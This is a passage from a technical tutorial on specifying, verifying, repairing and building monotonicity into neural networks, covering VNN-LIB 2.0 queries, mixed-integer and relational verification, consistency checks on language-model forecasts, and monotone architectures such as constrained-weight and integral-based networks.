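The loan requirement applies to the decision, while the formula above applies to the score. The decision meets the requirement if f(x′) ≥ c whenever f(x) ≥ c. A monotone score guarantees this at every cut-off, but the decision can be monotone even when the score is not. For example, if a score dips from 0.9 to 0.8 as income rises and the cut-off is 0.5, nobody loses a loan because of the dip. If the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, the score itself needs to be monotone.

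Some classifiers have one output for "approve" and another for "refuse", and the larger output determines the decision. Suppose that as income x goes from 0 to 1, the first output is 0.5 + 0.1x and the second is 0.4 + 0.3x. Both rise, but the decision changes from "approve" (0.5 against 0.4) to "refuse" (0.6 against 0.7). Wurm defines monotonicity as every output staying level or rising, which this network satisfies. For a two-output classifier, the formula should use the difference between the outputs instead.

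#### Whole numbers and categories

Suppose an input x is 1 if the applicant has repaid a loan before and 0 if not, and the network's score is 2.4x − 2.8 max(0, x − 0.5). The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, as it should, but it reaches 1.2 at x = 0.5. A check over the whole interval would report a violation because the score falls between x = 0.5 and x = 1, even though no applicant can have a value between 0 and 1. D should therefore contain only the values 0 and 1, if the tool allows it. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) uses a formulation that works on discrete inputs.

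Networks often receive a category as several on-off inputs. Three levels of education, for example, might become (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Moving up a level turns one input off and another on, so a formula in which only one input increases can't describe it. The specification can list the permitted pairs of codes, or the engineer can recode the levels as (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), so that each step up raises one input. Unordered categories, such as postcodes, belong among the inputs that the formula holds equal.

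### Slopes instead of pairs

For continuous inputs, the requirement also has a form that looks at one point at a time:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 almost everywhere in D.

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output when xᵢ changes and the other inputs are held fixed. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions at the points where a ReLU unit switches on or off, which together have zero volume, because the slope may not exist there.

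In the small network, the slope in x₁ is 0, 1 or 2, depending on which units are on, so the network is monotone in x₁. The slope in x₂ is −1 wherever only the first unit is on, which explains the violation found earlier.

The two forms agree for a ReLU network on a box, a domain that gives each input its own range. The output is continuous, so its change from x to x′ is the sum of the slopes along the path, each multiplied by the distance over which it applies. If no slope is negative, the output cannot decrease. This holds even when the path runs exactly along a kink, where the slope may be undefined, because the result holds for paths right beside it and the output is continuous. Conversely, if the slope is negative at any point, a nearby pair of inputs violates the constraint.

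The derivative test and the pairwise requirement can disagree when the output jumps. A decision that switches from "approve" to "refuse" as income rises past a certain level has slope 0 everywhere except at the switch, so it passes the derivative test but breaks the pairwise requirement. Decisions and networks with step-shaped units therefore need the pairwise form. A gap in the input domain D causes the same problem, because the score can fall across the gap without having a negative slope on either side.

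### Raising several inputs at once

If a score is monotone in income and also in years of employment, it can't fall when both rise, provided that the intermediate applicant, with the new income and the old years, is in D. This is because we can raise the income first and the years second, and neither step lowers the score. The intermediate applicant is always in D if D is a box, but may not be if D contains only consistent records. For example, if a network receives both monthly and annual income, no two consistent records differ in only one of these. A requirement that varies one of them alone therefore never applies, so the specification has to require that the score not fall when both rise together.

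More generally, monotonicity can be defined for any partial order, which can leave some pairs of inputs unranked. If x′ ranks at least as high as x, the model's output for x′ must be at least as high as its output for x. Wurm describes earlier work that expresses such orders as Ax ≤ Ax′, where each row of the matrix A gives the weights for a sum of inputs that must not fall from x to x′.

For example, the rows could be "income" and "income minus debt". An applicant who earns 10,000 dollars more and owes 10,000 dollars more must then score at least as high as before. Monotonicity in income and debt separately doesn't imply this, because the extra income can raise the score while the extra debt can lower it.

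### Forgetting to hold the other inputs equal

Suppose the formula keeps xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ but omits the condition on the other inputs. The function f = x₁ + x₂ increases in x₁, but the inputs (0, 1) and (0.5, 0) would violate this formula. The first input rises from 0 to 0.5 while the output falls from 1 to 0.5, but only because x₂ falls from 1 to 0.

The shortened formula is much stronger than monotonicity. Two applicants with equal incomes satisfy x₁ ≤ x′₁ in either order, so their scores must be equal, whatever their debts. If the input domain is a box, a network satisfies the formula only if its score depends on no feature except income.

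This mistake appears in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023). The paper turns requirements on pairs into ordinary verification problems by adding a small network that generates the pairs and another that tests the outputs. In its monotonicity example, the generating network makes input i at least as high in the second member of a pair as in the first, but leaves all the other inputs unrelated. The example requires the output not to increase, but the problem is the same. The paper's fairness example does hold the other inputs equal, so the omission looks like an oversight.

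To fix this, the generating network can take one applicant x and one extra income t, and output two copies of x, one with the lower of x's income and t, and one with the higher. This also reduces the search from 2n free numbers to n + 1.

Wurm's main definition avoids the mistake by requiring x′ − x to be zero in every position except i. A later remark in the same paper loosely describes this definition as the case of Ax ≤ Ax′ in which A selects a single coordinate. Taken literally, such a matrix has one row and gives only xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, which again leaves the other inputs free. To hold another input j equal, A needs two more rows, one for xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and one for −xⱼ ≤ −x′ⱼ.

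A counterexample makes the mistake easy to spot. If its two applicants differ in anything besides the chosen input, the specification is probably wrong.

### The constraint as a VNN-LIB 2.0 query

Suppose the loan network has three inputs: income, debt and years in the current job. After a first line that gives the version of the format, the query reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,3])
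  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 real [1,3])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1,1]))
...                             ; limits on every input
(assert (<= X[0,0] X2[0,0]))    ; income does not fall
(assert (== X[0,1] X2[0,1]))    ; same debt
(assert (== X[0,2] X2[0,2]))    ; same years in job
(assert (> Y[0,0] Y2[0,0]))     ; score falls
```

As in version 1.0, the assertions describe a violation, so "unsat" means the network is monotone in income within the limits. The solver can ignore rounding because the type is "real", whereas with "float32" it would have to check the network as it runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

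Small slips in these lines change the question:

| Change to the query | What the query then tests |
|---|---|
| Omit the two lines with == | Whether the score depends on income alone and never falls as income rises |
| Write >= in the last line | Nothing, because two identical applicants always give "sat" |
| Write < in the last line | Whether the score never rises with income |

The line with "equal-to" specifies that both declarations refer to the same network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) requires the two to use the same model file, so a second file that computes the same function doesn't qualify. The solver can then reuse results about one copy, such as bounds on its units, for the other.

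Version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output, so users had to merge the two copies of the network into one model. Roy and colleagues object that a solver can't share bounds between the copies inside a merged model, and that the file it verifies differs from the one engineers deploy.

Daggitt announced the new format in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), and the verification competition first used it in 2026. Every benchmark in the regular track had a version in the new format, but Ladner and colleagues report that tools reverted to the old one when they encountered unsupported constructs. A solver may also support only one network per query, in which case its users still have to merge the copies themselves.

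### What the constraint guarantees

If a network is monotone in income on D, no applicant in D can improve their score by hiding income. If it is monotone in every input, the score of every applicant in a box lies between the scores at the box's lowest and highest corners, so testing those two corners bounds every score in the box.

A monotonicity constraint doesn't limit the size of an effect. A network that gives everyone the same score is monotone, and so is one whose score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 for one extra dollar. A separate constraint, called a Lipschitz bound, can rule out such jumps by allowing the output to change by at most K times the largest change in any input. Boetius and Leue show how to write one.

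Monotonicity also does not limit error. A network that always estimates an aircraft's braking distance at half the true value satisfies the constraint, because its estimate rises with speed, but an aircraft that relies on it may run off the runway.

The phrase "all else equal" causes a subtler problem when one input depends on another. Suppose the third input is the ratio of debt to income instead of years in the job, and the score is income + 4 × ratio, with income in units of 100,000 dollars. This score is monotone in income when the ratio stays fixed. But if someone who earns 40,000 dollars and owes 10,000 gets a raise to 50,000, their ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and their score falls from 1.4 to 1.3. A verifier would correctly report that the network satisfies the constraint, even though the bank penalises this person for a raise.

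The query held the ratio equal, but a real applicant's ratio falls when their income rises and their debt stays the same. Replacing == with >= in the line for the ratio allows this, so the query covers the real case. It also covers records whose ratio doesn't match their debt and income, which could cause false alarms. VNN-LIB 2.0 can exclude these records with an assertion that ratio times income equals debt, if the solver supports products of variables.

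Inputs can also change together without a formula linking them. Someone who earns more because they changed jobs last month has fewer years in their current job, so the constraint doesn't apply between their old and new inputs, and their score may fall. Even requiring the network to be monotone in all its inputs doesn't determine how most pairs of applicants rank. With ten independent, continuous inputs, the chance that one of two random applicants is at least as high in all ten is 1 in 512. The chance is higher if the inputs tend to rise together.

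### Who asks for monotonicity

Wurm writes that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, but cites no regulation for this. A lender, insurer or hospital should find the rule that applies to it before treating the constraint as a legal duty. There is good reason to want the constraint even where no rule requires it, since it is hard to defend refusing someone a loan because they earn more.

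Some monotonicity constraints come from engineering. The verification competition includes networks that estimate how many database records match a query and others that choose the quality of a video stream. Ladner and colleagues explain that both uses require a larger output for a larger input.

Aviation regulations do not yet require monotonicity to be verified. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that future regulations may require it for chosen inputs, and they apply their method to a network that estimates braking distance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have studied formal methods for machine learning, which led to a report but no regulation. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, and Cofer (2023) lists monotonicity among the properties they verified.

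The competition uses networks for the same task, with a local version of the constraint. Each property covers shifts of 5% to 20% from a recorded set of sensor readings. As with local robustness, the fixed starting point makes this an ordinary safety property. The local version is easier to write in the old format, but it applies only near the recorded readings.

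## Checking whether a trained network is monotone

An engineer with a finished network and a written monotonicity constraint can choose between several checks. The cheap ones can either refute the constraint or prove it, but not both. The ones that can do both may run for a very long time. A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how they differ:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1).

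For x between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, and the output is x. For x between 1 and 2, both units are active, and the output is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The network is monotone on [0, 1] but not on [0, 2], so a monotonicity result is of little use unless it states the input domain.

The table lists the checks roughly in order of cost.

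| Check | If it finds no fault | If it finds a fault | Result for f on [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sampled pairs or slopes | No conclusion | Violated | Violated |
| Read the signs of the weights | Monotone | Undecided | Undecided |
| Bound the slope | Monotone | Undecided | Undecided |
| Search the on-off patterns for the lowest slope | Monotone | Violated, once a pair confirms it | Violated |
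| Compare two copies with a complete verifier | Monotone | Violated | Violated |

### Testing pairs and slopes

The simplest test is to take an input, raise the feature in question, and compare the outputs before and after. One failed pair proves that the network is not monotone in that feature. For f, half of all random pairs from [0, 2] fail, so a tester would find the violation almost immediately.

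The tester can also use the network's training software to compute slopes at random points. One backward pass gives the slope with respect to every input variable at once. Slope tests and pair tests find different faults. Suppose a score climbs slowly with income but drops sharply over a thousandth of the range, near the middle, and never recovers. A thousand random slopes would miss the drop about 37% of the time, while about half of all random pairs would straddle the drop and so reveal it. A shallow dip that soon recovers can escape both tests.

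Plotting the output against each feature in turn for one person's record is a common shortcut, but it can miss violations of monotonicity. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida, to predict whether a person would reoffend. The predicted risk should rise with four of the 13 features, all counts of earlier offences. For one person, all four plots looked monotone, yet lowering several counts together raised the predicted risk.

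Two features are enough to produce this effect:

| | No felonies | One felony |
|---|---|---|
| No misdemeanours | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| One misdemeanour | 0.5 | 0.6 |

For someone with one of each, removing either offence lowers the risk from 0.6 to 0.5, as it should, but removing both raises it to 0.8. Monotonicity fails in the top row, where adding a felony lowers the risk, and plots through this person's record never run along that row.

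Liu and colleagues also give an exact version of the test for one person. A solver finds the highest output among all records that have the same or lower values in the monotone features and match the person's record in the others. If that output doesn't exceed the person's own, lowering the monotone features can't raise the person's output. The person's output is a fixed number, so this check needs only one copy of the network. A lender could use it to answer a complaint from one applicant, but the result wouldn't apply to other applicants.

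### Bounding the slope

The proof that takes the least computation uses only the network's weights. The weight of a path from a monotone input to the output is the product of the weights along it. If no path has a negative weight, the network is monotone, because ReLU units never reverse the direction of a change. The function f has two paths, with weights 1 and −2, so this test cannot settle whether f is monotone. The test would also have been inconclusive for four networks that Liu and colleagues trained to be monotone and then examined. Between 28% and 43% of the paths in those networks had negative weights, but the positive paths outweighed them.

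A slope bound takes the units' states into account. The slope of f is s₁ − 2s₂, where each s is 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. Interval arithmetic treats s₁ and s₂ as independent, so it bounds the slope between −2 and 1. (On [0, 2] the first unit could be off only at x = 0, where its slope is undefined, but a cautious bound must include that point.) A lower bound of zero or more would have proved monotonicity. The bound of −2 proves nothing, because a slope of −2 would require the first unit to be off, which happens only if x ≤ 0, while the second is on, which happens only if x ≥ 1.

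If the verifier ignores single points, the bound improves to [−1, 1]. This bound is exact, but the bound alone isn't enough to tell whether any input reaches it. On [0, 1], the same refinement gives a slope of exactly 1, which proves that f is monotone there.

### Searching the on-off patterns exactly

Liu and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver to find the lowest slope that any input can produce. Each unit gets a variable z that must be 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For f on [0, 2], the problem is:

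minimise z₁ − 2z₂

subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, x ≤ 2z₁ and z₂ ≤ x ≤ 1 + z₂.

Setting z₁ = 0 forces x to be 0, and setting z₂ = 1 forces x to be at least 1, so the constraints exclude the pattern z₁ = 0, z₂ = 1 that gave the slope of −2. The lowest remaining slope is −1, which occurs when both units are on and x is anywhere from 1 to 2. Raising x from 1 to 2 gives a counterexample, because the output falls from 1 to 0.

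Solvers usually begin by letting each z take any value from 0 to 1. In this example, the relaxed problem has a minimum of −1.5, at x = 1, z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 1, and the solver then branches on z₁ because it is fractional. Most solvers can stop at any time and return a valid lower bound on the true minimum. If that bound is zero or more, the network is monotone and the solver doesn't need to finish.

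The monotonicity check took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer for networks that had 100 units in the first layer and were trained on COMPAS. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to solve the problem exactly when it has around a thousand integer variables.

#### False alarms at the kinks

On [0, 1], where f is monotone, the same formulation also returns −1. At x = 1 the second unit's sum is exactly zero, so the constraints allow either value of z₂, and one of them gives the slope of −1 that applies to inputs above 1, outside the domain. This kind of error can produce a false violation but can't hide a real one, so the engineer should look for a pair of inputs that violates the constraint before accepting a refutation. No such pair exists in [0, 1]. Fixing as "off" every unit whose sum never exceeds zero on the domain would have prevented this error.

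#### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, the slope is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. The direct formulation therefore needs a variable for each path. Three hidden layers of 20 units each have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths. Liu and colleagues say "more than 800" for this network, but their formula gives 8,000. They don't expect solvers to finish such a problem within an hour.

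One method cuts the network into blocks of two layers and checks each block separately. If every block is monotone, the whole network is too, but a monotone network can contain blocks that fail the check. For example, if the first block outputs 1 − x and the second subtracts its input from 1, the network outputs x, which is monotone, but both blocks fail. The method also checks each later block over a range computed from bounds on the earlier blocks, and this range may include values that the block never receives.

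Liu and colleagues avoid most of these failures by training every block to be monotone. They apply this requirement to half of the units in each block's upper layer and disconnect the other half from the monotone features, so the network can still respond freely to the other features. For a network trained without this scheme, the block check is worth a quick try, but a failed check is only weak evidence that the whole network is not monotone.

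#### Visiting every linear piece

The traversal method of Xu and colleagues, which moves from one linear region of a network to the next, can also check monotonicity. It only has to check the sign of one coefficient in each region, and if the sign is right in every region, the network is monotone on the whole domain. The function f has two regions on [0, 2], with slopes 1 and −1, so it is not monotone there.

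Traversal can list every region where the constraint fails, while a solver returns one violation. The full list helps when deciding what to do about a failure. In a demonstration with a 20-unit network, the domain contained five regions and the constraint failed in one of them.

Traversal suits networks with few inputs. With two inputs, twenty units in one layer can create at most 211 regions, but with ten inputs the limit is 616,666. Traversal also takes less computation on a smaller domain, because units that don't switch inside the domain don't divide it further.

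### Comparing two copies

The two-copy method checks whether f(x′) − f(x) can be negative when x′ is at least as large as x in the chosen input and equal to x in every other input. Because it doesn't use slopes, it avoids the rapid growth in the number of paths. For the network with three layers of 20 units, it needs 120 on-off choices, 60 for each copy.

An existing verifier can check the combined network if it accepts networks that branch and rejoin. Boetius and Leue called α,β-CROWN a promising candidate but ran no experiments.

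Ordinary bounds work poorly for this problem because they treat the two copies separately. On [0, 1], where f(x) = x, each copy's exact output range is 0 to 1. From these ranges alone, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1, which doesn't prove monotonicity. The ranges allow x = 1 together with x′ = 0, although the query requires x ≤ x′. Splitting units can't help, because the network is already linear on this domain.

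The verifier has to track the difference d = x′ − x, which is never negative. On [0, 1], the first unit passes d on unchanged and the second contributes nothing, so the outputs differ by exactly d. In general, if a unit's sum is higher by Δ in the second copy, its output is higher by an amount between 0 and Δ. On [0, 2], this rule bounds the output difference of f between −2d and d. Dividing by d gives the slope bounds of −2 and 1 again, so with one layer of units this method is as loose as interval bounds on the slope.

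Another problem is that the verifier may be unable to determine which copy has the larger sum at a unit in a deeper layer, because increases and decreases mix. It can always determine this in the first layer, because only one input changes. If Δ could be anything from −1 to 1, the usual linear bounds allow the unit's outputs in the two copies to differ by up to 0.5 even when Δ is zero, although equal sums always give equal outputs.

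#### Splitting on the difference

SABRE, a tool presented in August 2026 in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, removes this looseness by splitting on the sign of Δ, so that one case covers inputs where the first copy has the larger sum at the chosen unit and the other covers the reverse. Ordinary branch and bound instead splits on whether the unit is on in one of the copies. In the paper's small example, an ordinary split bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the sign of Δ raised the lower bound, which is the one that matters for monotonicity, to −0.067 and left the upper bound at 0.15.

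The experiments test global robustness, which limits how much the output may change between any two nearby inputs. The researchers first ran RaVeN, a verifier that tracks differences but doesn't split, then tried each kind of splitting on the problems RaVeN left unsolved. The table shows the better of two variants of ordinary splitting.

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by ordinary splitting | Added by SABRE |
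|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR images | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. Time limits ranged from 7 minutes for ACAS Xu to 2 hours for the hardest image problems. The largest of these networks has fewer than 10,000 units, so properties of input pairs remain much harder to verify than properties of single inputs.

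SABRE's advantage depends on how far apart the two inputs may be. On CIFAR, when each pixel could differ by one brightness level out of 256, ordinary splitting solved 16 extra problems and SABRE solved 5. When pixels could differ by three levels, SABRE solved 8 and ordinary splitting solved 4. The researchers attribute the reversal to the CIFAR network's many undecided units, because of which each split on a small difference has little effect. SABRE is also incomplete, meaning that a problem can stay open even after every possible split, because knowing which copy has the larger sum doesn't determine whether the unit is on.

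Nobody has shown how well these results carry over to monotonicity, where one input may differ a great deal and the others not at all. One experiment comes closer to this case by letting only an eighth of the inputs vary. All the splitting methods then solved between 39 and 41 of 45 problems, and SABRE needed about half as many subproblems as the others. When every input could vary, SABRE solved 24 and the others at most 17. The restricted case probably makes monotonicity look easier to check than it is, because it appears to hold the remaining inputs close to known values. A monotonicity query only requires those inputs to be equal in the two copies, and they can still lie anywhere in the domain.

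### Why no check is always fast

A short construction by Wurm shows why none of these methods can be both exact and reliably fast. It starts from a network g built from a 3-SAT formula, much like the one described earlier for single networks. The output of g lies between 0 and 1. If the formula has no solution, g is 0 everywhere, and if it has one, g reaches 1 at some input. Wurm adds one more input t, between 0 and 1, and one more unit:

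y = max(0, g(z) − t).

If g is 0 everywhere, y is always 0 and the network is monotone in t. If g(z) = 1 for some z, then raising t from 0 to 1 at that z lowers y from 1 to 0. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast exact check for monotonicity would solve 3-SAT quickly. Earlier work on rules extracted from networks showed that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

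Existing solvers are therefore the right kind of tool, and engineers need not wait for a fast special-purpose algorithm. Whether the solvers succeed depends on the network. Traversal suits networks with few inputs, and the mixed-integer search for the lowest slope suits those with a single hidden layer. For deeper networks, the two-copy method with bounds on the differences is the better choice.

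Monotonicity is even harder to check in networks with smooth, S-shaped (sigmoidal) units. Wurm shows that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. Checkers therefore tend to accept only piecewise linear networks or to give up completeness. Liu and colleagues give up completeness for smooth units. They divide the range of each unit's summed input into intervals and bound the unit's slope on each one, which makes the problem mixed-integer again. More intervals give a tighter bound but add integer variables. This method can prove monotonicity, but a negative bound leaves the question open. Designers who expect to need an exact answer have a good reason to choose ReLU units from the start.

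### Mapping where the constraint fails

*Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Guillaume Vidot and colleagues, 2022) measures how much of the input space violates monotonicity, which is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict when a network is monotone almost everywhere. The method uses a mixed-integer solver to sort the space into parts where monotonicity holds, parts where it fails and parts still undecided. The failing parts give a lower bound on the volume where monotonicity fails, and adding the undecided parts gives an upper bound. Further rounds refine the undecided parts, so the engineer can stop when the two bounds are close enough.

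We can do the same calculation for the small network f by cutting its domain, [0, 2], at 0.75 and 1.5. The constraint holds throughout the first part, fails throughout the last, and holds in only some of the middle part, so it fails on between 25% and 62.5% of the domain. Halving the middle part raises the lower bound to about 44%, closer to the true figure of 50%.

Vidot and colleagues applied their method to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Airbus wants a small network for this task because the physics models that engineers have developed and qualified usually need too much memory and computing power to run on board (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*).

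The dangerous error for this network is an estimate that is too short, and monotonicity makes that error easier to rule out. Suppose the estimate and the true distance both rise with speed. If the estimate at 60 metres per second is at least as long as the true distance at 62, the network doesn't underestimate at any speed in between. This comparison covers the whole range only if the network is monotone across it, so the location of any monotonicity failures matters as well as their size.

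Volume is a crude measure of risk because it weights every combination of inputs equally, although real landings cluster in a small part of the input space. A failure on 0.1% of the volume could affect many landings or none, and comparing the failing regions with flight records would show which.

### Ordered questions for language models

No current method can prove monotonicity for a large language model, which has billions of weights and takes text as input. A tester can still check pairs of inputs, because this requires only the model's answers. The tester writes questions whose correct answers must follow a known order. For example, the probability that an event happens by 2030 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2027. The tester doesn't need to know either probability, so the test also works on questions nobody can answer yet.

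Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr introduced this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that GPT-4 predicted sports records that moved back and forth over the years, although a record can only improve. In a test of legal decisions, a model granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the person's criminal record.

A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), measures such errors by the profit a trader could make from them. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance by 2027 and a 25% chance by 2030. A trader could sell a one-dollar bet on the event happening by 2027 for 30 cents and buy one on it happening by 2030 for 25 cents. The trader keeps 5 cents whatever happens, and gains another dollar if the event falls between the two dates. The paper also found that models with more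 consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate, so these tests can give a sign of a forecaster's quality before the outcomes are known.

A model that samples its answers gives different numbers each time, so if its average answers to two questions are equal, a single comparison comes out in the wrong order about half the time. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of 50 answers each has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so a fall of 0.1 would be convincing. The tester should also ask the two questions in separate conversations, because a model that sees both can adjust its second answer to fit its first.

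Holding all else equal is harder in text than in a table of numbers. Adding a felony to a written case also makes it longer and may suggest other facts about the defendant. Rewording the case without changing its content shows how much the answers vary for irrelevant reasons. As with smaller networks, answers in the right order can still be wrong.

### After a failure

The first step is to run the reported pair through the deployed network and rule out the rounding errors and specification mistakes described earlier.

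If the violation is real, the engineer may be able to restrict the domain. The network f satisfies the constraint on [0, 1], so the surrounding software could refuse inputs above 1 or replace them with 1. If it replaces them, the output rises to 1 and stays there, so the whole system is monotone on [0, 2], but it no longer distinguishes between inputs above 1. With several input variables, the region where the network fails may have a complicated shape, and a restriction simple enough to enforce may exclude many inputs that caused no violation.

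Retraining keeps the full domain. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random inputs in each training step, and ran the exact check after training. If the network failed, they multiplied the penalty's weight by ten and trained again. In early versions, the lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero, so they added a small constant to the penalty. Random inputs cover the space poorly when there are many features, so for a dataset with 276 features they first compressed the features without a monotonicity requirement into ten numbers. On four datasets, their networks were at least as accurate as the other monotone models compared, though some margins were tiny. On loan defaults, their network was 65.2% accurate and the best alternatives were 65.1% accurate.

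Repair changes the finished network directly. In f, replacing the weight −2 with −1 makes the network monotone, because the output then equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 above it. The outputs on [0, 1] don't change. Real networks seldom allow such a clean fix, because each weight affects the output for many inputs. A repaired network therefore needs the full monotonicity check again, along with new tests of its accuracy and of every other property already proved. Finding a repair is harder in general than checking one, since the new weights have to work for every input. Wurm places this problem one level above the problems with varying weights described earlier.

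## Building monotonicity into the model

Engineers can avoid repeated monotonicity checks by choosing a model design that is monotone for every possible setting of its weights, so training can't produce a violation. The drawback is that such a design may be unable to represent some useful monotone functions.

### Non-negative weights

The simplest design makes every weight zero or positive and uses activation functions that never decrease, so no path through the network can reverse the direction of a change. Training adjusts an unrestricted number w for each weight, and the network uses |w| or w² as the weight, so ordinary gradient methods still work. If only some inputs need to be monotone, the first-layer weights of the others can have either sign.

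With ReLU units, this design can produce only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, because ReLU is convex and adding or composing non-decreasing convex functions gives another convex function. Many real relationships flatten out instead, as when extra income matters less to someone who is already rich. A simple example is min(x, 1) for x between 0 and 2. A convex function's value at x = 1 can't exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2, so the network's maximum error is at least 0.25, however many units it has. The best fit is 0.25 + 0.5x, which is off by 0.25 at x = 0, 1 and 2.

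The usual remedy was an S-shaped activation, which flattens at both ends. Earlier researchers had proved that four layers of step-shaped units can approximate any monotone function. But Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that S-shaped units train slowly once their inputs reach the flat parts of the curve. The units' outputs are also bounded, so the network can't extrapolate a trend beyond its training data.

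Sartor and colleagues proved that each unit needs to flatten on only one side, provided that successive layers flatten on opposite sides. ReLU flattens on the left, and its mirror image min(0, z) flattens on the right. Together they make a step:

max(0, 1 + min(0, αx − 0.5)).

This function is 0 when αx is at most −0.5 and 1 when αx is at least 0.5. The ramp in between narrows as α grows. The proof uses three hidden layers to match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points. The first layer cuts the input space into half-spaces. The next two combine these into regions where the target is at least a given value, and the output layer adds up the steps from each value to the next.

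The same theorem also covers networks that use ReLU throughout and have only zero or negative weights. Each layer reverses the direction of monotonicity, so a network with an even number of layers is still monotone, and four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function. For example, min(x, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) needs one ReLU unit and two weights of −1.

In their experiments, Sartor and colleagues let each weight take either sign and changed the layer's formula instead:

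W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative weights, and σ is the activation. As x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays level, so multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises or stays level. The network trained from standard initial values without noticeable extra computation. It is still unknown whether activations that never flatten, such as leaky ReLU, can work in these designs.

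ReLU networks with weights of a fixed sign also stay monotone under rounding, as long as the machine performs the operations in the same order every time. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so each multiplication and addition remains monotone.

### Min-max networks, lattices and integrals

A min-max network computes several groups of linear functions with non-negative weights, then takes the maximum within each group and the minimum of those maxima. The linear functions never decrease when an input increases, and taking a maximum or minimum preserves this property, so the network is monotone. For example, it can represent min(x, 1) with two groups, one containing x and the other the constant 1. In theory, min-max networks can approximate any monotone function, but Liu and colleagues say they don't work well in practice. One likely reason is that a single linear function determines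 the output for each input, so each training example adjusts only that function. Newer versions replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations.

A lattice network stores output values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone in an input if no stored value falls from one grid point to the next along that input. The table of felonies and misdemeanours in the previous section is a lattice with four points, and enforcing four inequalities between its values would have prevented the violation. Even with two points per input, a grid for the 13 COMPAS features has 8,192 values. Deep lattice networks combine many small lattices instead, but Liu and colleagues report that these networks need a large number of parameters to perform well.

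Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have a learned curve on every connection. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) constrains these curves to rise. A list of coefficients describes each curve, and the curve rises if the coefficients do. Each coefficient is the previous one plus exp(ω), where ω can be any real number. Since exp(ω) is always positive, the coefficients always rise. An engineer can plot the individual curves to see what the network has learned.

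Integration gives another design, which *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces to work by Wehenkel and Louppe in 2019. They train a network g whose output is always positive and use its integral:

f(x, z) = c(z) + ∫₀ˣ g(t, z) dt.

A model can be made monotone in one input by writing it as f(x, z) = ∫₀ˣ g(t, z) dt + c(z), where x is the monotone input, z stands for the other inputs, g is a network with positive output, and c is an unrestricted network. The slope of f in x is g(x, z), which is positive, so f rises with x. The weights of g need no sign limits. Each output takes many evaluations of g because the computer has to approximate the integral, and a crude approximation can break the guarantee. For example, if the program evaluates g only at the midpoint, it estimates the integral as x·g(x/2), leaving out z for brevity. If g drops from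 1 to 0.1 at t = 0.5, this estimate falls from 0.9 at x = 0.9 to 0.11 at x = 1.1. The construction also handles only one monotone input, so a model with several has to combine several integrals.

All these designs take a fixed list of inputs. Recurrent networks take sequences instead, and *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* notes that a credit bureau has patented monotone recurrent networks for credit-risk indicators.

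### A linear term that cancels every fall

If a function never falls by more than λ per unit of an input, adding λ times that input makes it monotone. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ, and define

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (the sum of the monotone inputs).

The proof takes one line. For every monotone input xᵢ,

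∂f/∂xᵢ = ∂g/∂xᵢ + λ ≥ −λ + λ = 0.

The network from the previous section, max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1), has slopes of 1 and −1 on [0, 2]. With λ = 1, the sum rises to 2 at x = 1 and then stays level.

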